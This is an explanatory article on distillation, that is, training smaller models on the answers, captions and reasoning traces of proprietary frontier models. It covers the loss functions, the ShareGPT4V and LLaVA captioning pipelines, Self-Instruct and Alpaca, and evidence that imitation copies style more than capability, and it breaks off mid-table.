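# Training Other Models on the Outputs of a Proprietary Frontier Model: Quality, Redundancy and Dependence

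## Teacher models, student models and training on outputs

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink their own models, so that a small model could do most of what a large one did at lower cost. Many developers now use it to learn from models they do not own. They send prompts to a stronger model through its provider's paid interface, store the answers, and train on them. Alpaca, a small Stanford chat model trained on an OpenAI model's answers, is an early example in language modelling. ShareGPT4V, a collection of image captions written by OpenAI's GPT-4V, is a similar example for models that take in images as well as text. Training data written by a model instead of a person is called synthetic data.

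### Closed and open-weight models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to turn text into probabilities for the next word. What outsiders can get from a model depends on who holds its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include several models, with steps before and after them, so a customer cannot be certain that one model alone wrote the answer. GPT-5 and Claude are closed in this sense. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it themselves and compute the full set of probabilities behind the output for any input, which matters a good deal for distillation.

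A model can have open weights without being open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not the training code, and under a restrictive licence. A few fully open models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, also come with their training data. A provider can open a closed model later, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody can close an open-weight model after its release. The most capable model is usually closed, but the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI.

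### The stages of training

Developers train language models in a fairly standard order, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The first stage is pretraining, in which the model starts with random weights and processes up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from the web. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet much use as an assistant.

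Post-training then shapes the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of inputs, each paired with the output they want, using the same calculation as in pretraining but different text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from people's preferences, a program that checks a sum or runs code, or another model.

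*On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how training on example answers differs from training on scores. An example answer supplies a target for every token, whereas a score is one number for a whole attempt. If a model answers a maths problem with 21 and gets no reward, training makes that attempt less likely, but the score doesn't show which step was wrong.

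### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The classic form of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better results than relying on one, but running them all for every user takes too much computation. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a single small network could be trained to reproduce what such a group had learned. Hinton and colleagues generalised the idea by training the small network to match the probabilities that the large system gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones, which also carry information. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot.

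On MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors, and a smaller student network trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the student also trained on the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, presumably because it had learned from the teacher's probabilities which 2s, 5s and 8s look a little like a 3.

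The calculation runs as follows. A network computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each candidate answer $i$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones become large enough to influence training. Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's, and $y$ for the correct answer where the developer knows it. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

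$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,\alpha\,T^2\sum_i q_i^{(T)}\log p_i^{(T)}\;-\;(1-\alpha)\log p_y^{(1)}$$

The first part is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the second part. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the first part's gradient by roughly that factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses an equivalent form of the first part and gives typical values of 2 to 20 for the temperature and 0.5 to 0.9 for $\alpha$. In a language model, the candidates are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the loss is summed over every position in the text.

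### Learning from the teacher's text

A developer can use this loss only with access to the teacher's probabilities, and many closed models' interfaces do not expose them, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) observes. With teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude, according to *SODA* (2026), the developer gets generated text and nothing else. The usual recourse is supervised fine-tuning on that text. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the student minimises the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

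$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss.

Kim and Rush (2016) arrived at this formula in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* while compressing translation models. They reasoned that the student should ideally match the teacher's probabilities for entire sentences, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute the sum over all of them. They replaced the sum with a single sentence, the best translation that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. For German to English, that sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, and Kim and Rush acknowledge that it "seems like a poor approximation".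 Even so, a student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000 and ran ten times faster.

A commercial interface normally returns an answer drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, which need not be the most probable one. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that this case leads to the same loss too. Estimating the full loss over all tokens from the tokens the teacher drew, then dropping the term that does not depend on the student, leaves $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over enough draws it averages out to the full loss.

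An example with invented numbers shows what a single draw leaves out. The text so far is "The ship sailed into the", and the next word has three candidates. For each word, the last two columns give the target minus the student's current probability. At temperature 1, this difference gives the direction and relative size of the change that one training step makes to the student's logits.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Change when training on all three probabilities | Change when training on the one sample "harbour" |
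|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| port | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| kitchen | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

With the full probabilities, the student moves towards "port" and sharply away from "kitchen". With the sample, both words count as equally wrong, and the step lowers "port" although the teacher rates it higher than the student does. The ranking of the words that the teacher did not happen to choose has vanished, and so has its degree of confidence in the word it did choose. (A temperature of 2 would have brought that ranking out further, by turning the teacher's numbers into 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09.)

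Sampling the next word many times would fix this, because the average change in the last column would converge on the column beside it, though "kitchen" would appear only about once in fifty draws. In practice, developers often buy one answer per prompt. Even when they buy several, the answers soon diverge, and after that each text provides only one sample of the next word at each position.

Training on outputs has a second weakness, which having the teacher's full probabilities for the same text would not fix. The student trains only on continuing text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab notes that once the student makes an early mistake of its own, it faces a situation the training text never covered, and errors compound over a long answer.

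Gains from plain fine-tuning accordingly vary a lot. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat to fine-tune students that could already follow instructions. GPT-4o graded the models and gave the teacher 51.7. A student with 3 billion parameters rose from 45.8 to 47.5, and one with 14 billion rose from 50.0 to 50.6. Thinking Machines Lab had better results with a raw base model of 8 billion parameters, which reached 60% on AIME 2024, a hard American maths competition, after fine-tuning on an open-weight teacher's worked solutions to 400,000 prompts. How much the student already knows and how much text the developer can gather seem to matter at least as much as the missing probabilities.

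### Four jobs for a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a teacher model. One is to have it write answers for a student to imitate. The report presents all four as ways to extract capabilities without permission, but developers also use them on their own models.

The most familiar use of a teacher model is to write training examples. In Self-Instruct, developers start with a small set of human-written instructions and repeatedly prompt the teacher to invent new tasks with inputs and outputs. Teachers can also produce examples by captioning large sets of images.

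A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that comes before a final answer. OpenThoughts, a public dataset, collects such traces in mathematics, science and programming. Traces are valuable because they give the student a target for every intermediate step, and many providers of closed models hide them for that reason.

A developer can use a teacher model to clean existing data by asking it which items are duplicates, errors or junk. The student need not train on anything the teacher wrote. Cleaning may mean removing worthless web pages before pretraining or catching a subtle error in a proof before fine-tuning.

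The fourth job is to grade the student's outputs during reinforcement learning. CNAS notes that checking 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether a program was translated correctly into another programming language takes a very capable grader. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text from the teacher. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and writes four to twelve grading criteria. It then passes or fails each student answer on each criterion, and the weighted share of passes becomes the reward. On one number-theory problem, this method gave 0.77 to an incomplete but honest argument and 0.23 to a fabricated one, while a single overall score gave them 0.70 and 0.55.

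Hong and colleagues also compared several methods, using the same open-weight teacher, the same 4-billion-parameter student and the same set of about 17,000 maths problems. The student averaged 15.6% on four competition tests before training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised that to 17.3%. A method that used the teacher's probabilities reached 32.8%, and the text-only grading method reached 45.9%. The teacher itself averaged 56.5%.

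The first two results don't isolate the effect of losing the probabilities, because the method that used them also corrected the student on its own attempts, and fine-tuning did not. The grading result suggests that feedback on the student's own mistakes helps more than the probabilities do, at least for mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. If so, a closed interface limits customers less than the missing probabilities suggest, because they can ask for grades as easily as for answers.

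### Why developers do it, and when they have permission

People who can write good training examples are scarce and expensive. Natural Instructions, a dataset written by people, covers 61 tasks. Someone has to write the instructions and examples for each task added to such a collection, whereas a teacher model can propose hundreds of tasks in an afternoon. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models trained on Unnatural Instructions, a somewhat noisy machine-written counterpart, did about as well as models trained on carefully curated human data. They also cite a projection that developers will have used up the public stock of human text by around 2028. CNAS suggests, as an inference rather than a finding, that scarcity is a bigger problem in China, where the business of hiring experts to write training data is less developed.

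Training on a teacher's outputs also saves time and computation. A developer has to generate the teacher's text only once and can reuse it for students of several sizes, as *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) does. Distillation can also replace reinforcement learning, which is slow. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which spent 17,920 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning to bring a small model to 67.6% on AIME 2024. Having the teacher grade each token of the student's attempts took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%. This method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a company that owns its teacher or has downloaded one.

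Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Black Forest Labs did this with its premium image generator, according to CNAS. OpenAI has also sold distillation tools to business customers who want custom versions of its models. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building Olmo 3.

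All of these are cases of authorised distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, applies that term to distillation inside a company, or from an open model whose licence permits it. Unauthorised distillation breaks the provider's terms or its rules of access, for instance by using accounts under false names or connecting from countries the provider does not serve. Authorised and unauthorised distillation use the same loss and may use the same prompts, which is why the Forum calls detection a significant technical challenge.

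Providers usually use the term "adversarial distillation", but its meaning varies between organisations. The Forum's description centres on malicious actors, who often break a provider's terms. CNAS reserves the term for large-scale extraction from American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. In a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but call those companies' campaigns malicious. A European university group that trains a freely available model on a closed model's captions fits neither CNAS's definition nor the agencies' description. The group may still be in breach of contract, since most commercial providers' terms forbid using outputs to train competing models.

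## Image captions written by GPT-4V as training data

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, a small network called a projector converts the vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the text. To make the parts work together, developers train them on images paired with text. The web has billions of these pairs, but the text is mostly "alt text", the short and often inaccurate label that a site attaches to an image. Captions written by people are more reliable but also brief. Those in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, average 52 characters.

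In 2023, researchers began using OpenAI's models to write longer image descriptions. A student model trains on these descriptions with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ from the previous section, with the image added to the prompt. Most work on GPT-4V's captions dates from 2023 and 2024, and newer teacher models have since replaced GPT-4V.

### LLaVA's descriptions from text alone

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, a vision-language model, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. The version of GPT-4 they used as a teacher accepted only text, so they first had to describe each photograph in words. The prompt for each COCO image contained its human-written captions and a list of the objects in it, each with four coordinates for a box around it. In one example, five captions mention people fitting luggage into a vehicle in an underground car park, and the list gives coordinates for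 a person, a backpack and a suitcase.

GPT-4 used this material to write conversations about the image, detailed descriptions, and questions that require some reasoning, with their answers. The researchers wrote a few examples of each kind by hand as a guide. The resulting dataset had 158,000 examples, including 23,000 detailed descriptions. All three kinds were useful. On a 90-question test graded by GPT-4, a student model trained only on the conversations scored 73.8, and one trained on everything scored 85.1.

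The prompt required more detail than it supplied. The detailed descriptions average 609 characters, whereas five COCO captions of average length total about 260. The boxes add names and positions but no colours, materials, facial expressions or words on signs. The instructions for conversations also told GPT-4 to answer in the tone of someone looking at the picture. GPT-4 could only guess the missing details from what is usual in such a scene, and the training data then presented these guesses as correct answers. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) found wrong answers of this kind in LLaVA's data, for instance on questions about colour and location.

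Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to make a replacement called LVIS-Instruct4V. GPT-4V received each picture and its human-drawn boxes, and wrote 220,000 examples for 110,000 images. The researchers retrained the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, with the new conversations in place of LLaVA's data. The model's score rose from 35.4 to 40.2 on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions, but fell from 71.6 to 69.0 on a set of illustrated science questions. It also fell from 85.9 to 85.3 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. A teacher with access to the image therefore improved the student's answers overall, but did not make the student less likely to invent objects on this test.

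### The ShareGPT4V pipeline

The best-known set of GPT-4V captions is *ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023). It covers about 100,000 images: 50,000 from COCO, 30,000 from three web collections, 20,000 from SAM (a set of photographs for training models to outline objects), and about 2,000 of paintings, landmarks, celebrities and scenes containing text.

The researchers began and ended every prompt with the same instructions to describe only what GPT-4V could determine with confidence, avoid lists, and keep aesthetic remarks to a minimum. The middle of the prompt depended on the source of the image. For ordinary photographs, they asked for the types, colours, number, actions and positions of objects, and for any visible text. For paintings, they asked about style and genre. For landmarks and celebrities, they included the name in the prompt so that GPT-4V would not, for example, describe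 the Eiffel Tower only as a tall iron tower. When a caption correctly names an actor, the name may therefore have come from the prompt rather than from GPT-4V recognising the actor.

The captions averaged 942 characters, about 18 times the length of COCO's. GPT-4V did not always follow the instruction about aesthetics. Its description of a boy at bat ends by mentioning tension, excitement and "the promise of action". Similar stock phrases recur in the dataset.

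A hundred thousand captions were enough for fine-tuning but not for the earlier stage that connects the image encoder to the language model. To get more without paying OpenAI for each one, Chen and colleagues trained their own captioner. They started from InternLM-XComposer, an open model containing a 7-billion-parameter language model, and doubled the width and height of the images it could accept. Training on the GPT-4V captions took three hours on 16 A100 processors. They used the same instruction for every image this time, so the resulting model, Share-Captioner, did not need source-specific prompts.

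Share-Captioner then described 1.2 million further images in about 44 A100 GPU-days, or roughly three seconds of GPU time per caption. These captions average 826 characters. The dataset most people call ShareGPT4V therefore contains about twelve captions by Share-Captioner for every one by GPT-4V. Later work sometimes misses this distinction. For example, *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a much larger image dataset, credits all 1.2 million captions to GPT-4V.

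Chen and colleagues compared Share-Captioner's second-hand captions with GPT-4V's by having both models describe 100 images and asking ten volunteers which description was better. The volunteers preferred GPT-4V's in 38.2% of cases and Share-Captioner's in 35.3%, and found the two comparable in 26.5%. If every volunteer judged every pair, that is 382 votes against 353, a gap that chance could easily produce. The result is decent evidence that people like the two models' captions about equally, but weaker evidence that the captions are equally accurate, because nobody counted errors and an invented detail, if fluently written, can make a caption seem better.

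### What the captions added

LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data has 665,000 examples, including the 23,000 detailed descriptions that text-only GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA. In their first test of the captions, Chen and colleagues replaced those descriptions, 3.5% of the data, with captions from GPT-4V and left the rest unchanged. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, including two variants from the paper's supplement. The maximum score is 2,000 on MME perception and 100 on the other tests.

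| Detailed descriptions used in fine-tuning | MME perception | MMBench | SEED | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from text-only GPT-4 | 1510.7 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
| 23,000 from GPT-4V, truncated | 1513.1 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 32.3 | 67.5 |
| 23,000 from GPT-4V, full length | 1516.9 | 65.3 | 66.8 | 34.0 | 71.6 |
| 100,000 from GPT-4V, full length | 1540.3 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 36.7 | 72.3 |

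Every score rose, but by very different amounts. The 23,000 full captions added a point or less on the multiple-choice tests MMBench and SEED, 3.5 points on MM-Vet and 8.2 on LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4 grades free-form answers on the last two, so some of those gains may reflect a style that GPT-4 scores highly. The swap also raised the MMBench scores of other models, by 2.7 points for the original LLaVA, where it changed 14.5% of the data, and by 1.5 for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat.

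Part of the benefit came from the images. The 23,000 captions in the table apparently describe only COCO images, as did the descriptions they replaced. When Chen and colleagues took the same number of captions from all their sources, the MME perception score reached 1542.1 and MMBench 66.8, although the SEED score hardly changed. The teacher and the number of captions were the same, so the extra improvement must be due to the more varied images and the prompts that went with them.

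Share-Captioner's second-hand captions improved the model more than GPT-4V's own did, at least as the researchers used them. After training on 1.2 million Share-Captioner captions and then the usual fine-tuning, with no GPT-4V captions in the fine-tuning data, the model scored 1557.2 on MME perception, 67.4 on MMBench and 68.5 on SEED. Adding GPT-4V captions to the fine-tuning data raised these scores to 1567.4, 68.8 and 69.7. The finished model, ShareGPT4V-7B, came first on nine of eleven benchmarks against competitors that included larger models and one trained on 1.4 billion samples.

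This comparison changes more than the captions, since the student also saw more images and had more of its parameters trained. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the captions by training the same student in the same way on 558,000 images with two sets of captions. The student scored 66.2 on MMBench and 66.9 on SEED with captions from BLIP, an older model that writes about 54 characters per image, and 68.3 and 68.9 with captions from Share-Captioner. The gain of about two points on each test is a fair estimate of what the longer, better captions contributed at that stage.

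Earlier developers had generally frozen the image encoder during this stage, partly because poor captions might damage it. With detailed captions, however, training the second half of the encoder's layers raised the MME perception score from 1515.2 to 1567.4. The first 100,000 captions improved performance markedly, and performance levelled off after about a million.

### Detail against accuracy

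GPT-4V's captions contain more detail than LLaVA's and, because GPT-4V was given the image, presumably fewer hallucinations. In their supplement, Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two differences by cutting the GPT-4V captions to the average length of the descriptions they replaced. The student's MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 with the original descriptions to 32.3 with the truncated captions and 34.0 with the full ones. They attributed the first gain to fewer hallucinations and the second to more detail, and concluded that both help, with detail helping slightly more across the five tests.

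The argument assumes that truncation leaves the hallucination rate unchanged, which Chen and colleagues do not measure. If GPT-4V makes more mistakes towards the end of a caption, where it describes backgrounds and atmosphere, truncation removes the least accurate part. The first step would then overstate the benefit of full captions' accuracy, and the second would mix the benefit of detail with the harm of extra errors. The steps are also small, each equal to about four of MM-Vet's 218 questions.

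Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, returned to the question with newer models. They kept ShareGPT4V's mix of 1.2 million images and had ten open-weight captioners describe all of it, so that only the captions differed between training runs. To measure the captions, they had people write long descriptions of 300 other images and broke these into checklists of single facts. A language model then marked each fact as right, wrong or absent in a given caption. Coverage $C$ is the percentage of facts that the caption addresses at all, and precision $P$ is the percentage of those that it gets right:

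$$C = 100\times\frac{N_{\text{right}}+N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{right}}+N_{\text{wrong}}+N_{\text{absent}}},\qquad P = 100\times\frac{N_{\text{right}}}{N_{\text{right}}+N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A caption that gets 40 of 100 facts right and 10 wrong, and omits the other 50, has a coverage of 50 and a precision of 80. The captions went into training two vision-language models, scored on 16 tests of image understanding, and two image generators, scored on how well their pictures match a prompt. These are five of the ten captioners, with the average score of the students in each group:

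| Captioner | Coverage | Precision | Image understanding | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.6 | 77.7 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 65.6 |

In a regression across all ten captioners, coverage predicted image understanding, while precision had no significant effect. Each additional ten points of coverage was associated with a gain of 1.2 points for one student and 2.2 for the other. For image generation, precision was the only significant predictor. The generation result looks solid because the two captioners with the lowest precision produced the worst generators, by about five points.

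The understanding result is less certain. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B had the lowest coverage of the ten captioners and got barely half of its facts right, yet models trained on its captions did better than those trained on InternVL3.5-38B's. The best and worst captioners were less than four points apart on understanding, and ten captioners from four families are a small sample for a regression. Precision is also measured against a checklist that leaves out objects the captioner invents entirely, so these don't lower the score, even though they are the main concern with LLaVA's data. When Liu and colleagues looked only at hallucination tests, precision seemed to matter more than coverage, but neither effect was statistically significant.

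The two studies support using detailed captions to train models that answer questions about images, even if the added detail brings some mistakes, but they don't show that the mistakes are harmless.

### ALLaVA and ShareGPT4Video

In *ALLaVA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group in Shenzhen, used GPT-4V far more heavily and did not train an intermediate captioner. They wanted to know whether better data could make up for a smaller student model. They prompted GPT-4V to describe each image in detail, then propose five difficult questions and choose one at random, and finally answer it, showing the evidence and reasoning, all in a single reply.

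The order matters because GPT-4V described the image before writing the answer, so it could draw on its description as well as on the image. In a small manual check, answers written this way were more accurate than direct ones, though still imperfect. One request also yields two training examples, a caption and a question with its answer.

The researchers ran the full procedure on 469,000 web images. For about 195,000 more from Vision-FLAN, a collection of existing image tasks, they kept the human-written questions, which were varied but simple, and had GPT-4V replace the terse answers with explanations. In total, they obtained 664,000 captions and 663,000 question-and-answer pairs.

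The researchers first added the data to the training of two existing small models, MobileVLM-v2 and Mipha-3B, and both improved on all five benchmarks tested. They then trained their own small models, the best of which was built on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. It scored 41.1 on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, against 34.4 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. But Phi-3-mini is also newer than the language model in LLaVA-1.5, so the data alone doesn't explain the difference.

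A fairer comparison is between ALLaVA-Phi2, Mipha-3B and TinyLLaVA, since all three use the same language model, Phi-2. On MLLM-Bench, where GPT-4V grades free-form answers, ALLaVA-Phi2 scored 43.6, Mipha-3B 23.1 and TinyLLaVA 29.8. On GQA, which asks short questions about objects and their relations, ALLaVA-Phi2 scored 48.8, Mipha-3B 63.9 and TinyLLaVA 62.1. ALLaVA-Phi2 also trailed both models at reading text in images and on MME perception. Chen and colleagues suggest that a coarser image encoder held their models back on perception. But the results also fit the training data, which was mostly long explanations, since ALLaVA-Phi2 was much better than the other two at the kind of answer GPT-4V writes and worse at giving short correct ones.

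In the same year, several of the ShareGPT4V researchers extended their method to video. Chen, Wei and colleagues report in *ShareGPT4Video* that GPT-4V did not accept video and confused the order of events when given many frames at once. So they had it describe the first frame in full, then gave it two neighbouring frames at a time, with the previous description of changes, and asked what was different. Text-only GPT-4 then merged these descriptions into one caption. They captioned 40,000 videos this way and used the results to train a captioner, which described another 4.8 million. The trained captioner therefore produced about 120 captions for each original one, compared with about 12 in ShareGPT4V.

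### Captioning pipelines in 2025 and 2026

In *Enhancing Large Vision-Language Models with Ultra-Detailed Image Caption Generation*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used the same general method with GPT-4o, but gave it more help than GPT-4V had received. Specialised programs listed and located the objects in each image and read any text, and the prompt included these results along with the caption from the original web page. A small open-weight model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, then suggested what else the description should cover, and GPT-4o expanded it. The researchers used the resulting 320,000 captions to train a captioner based on Qwen2-VL-7B, expressly to end the reliance on costly closed models.

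Zeng and colleagues had the captioner describe 200,000 new images, scored the captions with an open-weight model, and had people correct the 70,000 that scored worst. They say they used people rather than GPT-4o for the corrections because GPT-4o often miscounts crowds and misplaces or misses partly hidden objects, so it could add new errors.

Published pipelines in 2026 rely mostly on open-weight captioners for very large collections, mainly because of cost. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a corpus of images for training generators, rules out closed models as "prohibitively expensive" for the whole collection. Its developers compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL and chose the 4-billion-parameter version, which captioned everything in about 1,500 H100 GPU-hours. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, the developers of X-Omni recaptioned 200 million images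 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while those of Diffusion-4K used GPT-4o. Diffusion-4K's collection has only about 14,000 images. Projects such as PixMo and PerceptionLM set out to avoid closed models' captions altogether.

Closed models remain very good at captioning, and they generally scored high on both coverage and precision in the *CAPEval* comparison. Some developers now have them supervise captioning instead of writing the captions. For *Mage-VL* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B wrote millions of captions. GPT-5 scored samples of its captions on a set of criteria, and the developers used the scores to improve the captioning prompt over repeated rounds.

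To build the MONET dataset, Aubin and colleagues reduced 2.9 billion image-text pairs to 103.8 million and captioned the images with Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three open-weight models, Florence-2-Large, InternVL3-8B and ShareGPT4V-7B. They used several captioners because a single one ties an image generator to one way of writing prompts. In a smaller trial, they trained four generators on captions from one captioner each and a fifth on a mixture, then tested all five with prompts in every style. The generator trained on the mixture produced the pictures that best matched the prompts. The one trained only on ShareGPT4V-7B captions produced the most realistic pictures by a standard statistical measure, on which the mixture came last.

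Chen and colleagues trained ShareGPT4V-7B in 2023 on GPT-4V's captions and Share-Captioner's imitations of them. Through this model, GPT-4V's descriptions of about 100,000 images still influence a dataset a thousand times larger and the 4-billion-parameter image generator that Aubin and colleagues trained on that dataset.

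## Answers and reasoning traces as training data for language models

To train a general assistant on a teacher model's outputs, a developer first needs questions, which can come from users, old exams, existing datasets or the teacher itself. The developer then stores either the teacher's answers alone or the answers with the reasoning that led to them. Both the source of the questions and the inclusion of reasoning affect what the student model learns.

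### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model, to produce the questions as well as the answers. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. The procedure then had four steps:

1. A prompt showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the seed tasks and two that it had generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
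2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels, and all others.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an output for each instruction. For classification tasks it chose the label first, because otherwise the inputs were lopsided. For a task on detecting grammar errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
4. A program discarded faulty examples, along with any instruction that shared too long a sequence of words with an existing one. The rest joined the pool for the next round.

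Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, with one example each, and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, so the teacher and the student were the same model. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, OpenAI's own version trained with human-written examples, scored 40.8. GPT-3 learned to treat a prompt as a request and to stop when the answer was complete, which it had rarely done before. It can hardly have gained new knowledge from its own partly wrong answers. Learning this behaviour needs little data, as the score on these tasks levelled off after a few hundred instructions, and people's ratings on a second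 set of 252 practical requests almost levelled off after 16,000.

However, the student did 10% better in the human ratings when the researchers kept the instructions but replaced GPT-3's outputs with those of a better teacher, a newer InstructGPT model.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built on that last result. They started from the same 175 seed tasks and had the newer model, text-davinci-003, write both the instructions and the answers. They also simplified the procedure by requesting 20 instructions at a time, skipping the classification step and generating one example per instruction. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees, and fine-tuning the student, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

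Other groups soon published similar models. One was Vicuna, whose developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and claimed it had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Some people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

### *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained three student models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of the data was broad, combining about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on the messaging service Discord. The researchers paid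 OpenAI nothing for it because other people had put the text online.

About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers had removed prompts about programming because crowd workers could not judge those answers reliably.

They then tested the student models on standard benchmarks of exam knowledge (MMLU), facts from Wikipedia (Natural Questions) and programming (HumanEval). Training on the broad data raised none of these scores above the original LLaMA's and lowered some. Scores improved with a larger student model, but not with more training data.

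Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contradiction to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate at which a second ChatGPT answer also used a list. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning method with the same structure as ChatGPT, giving an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was wrong. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings. Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher came from the same kind of comparison, so it is weak evidence that the two models were equally capable.

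The researchers also tried a narrow dataset. They took ten questions from Natural Questions, had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with short answers, and trained only on those. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

| Model | No imitation data | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
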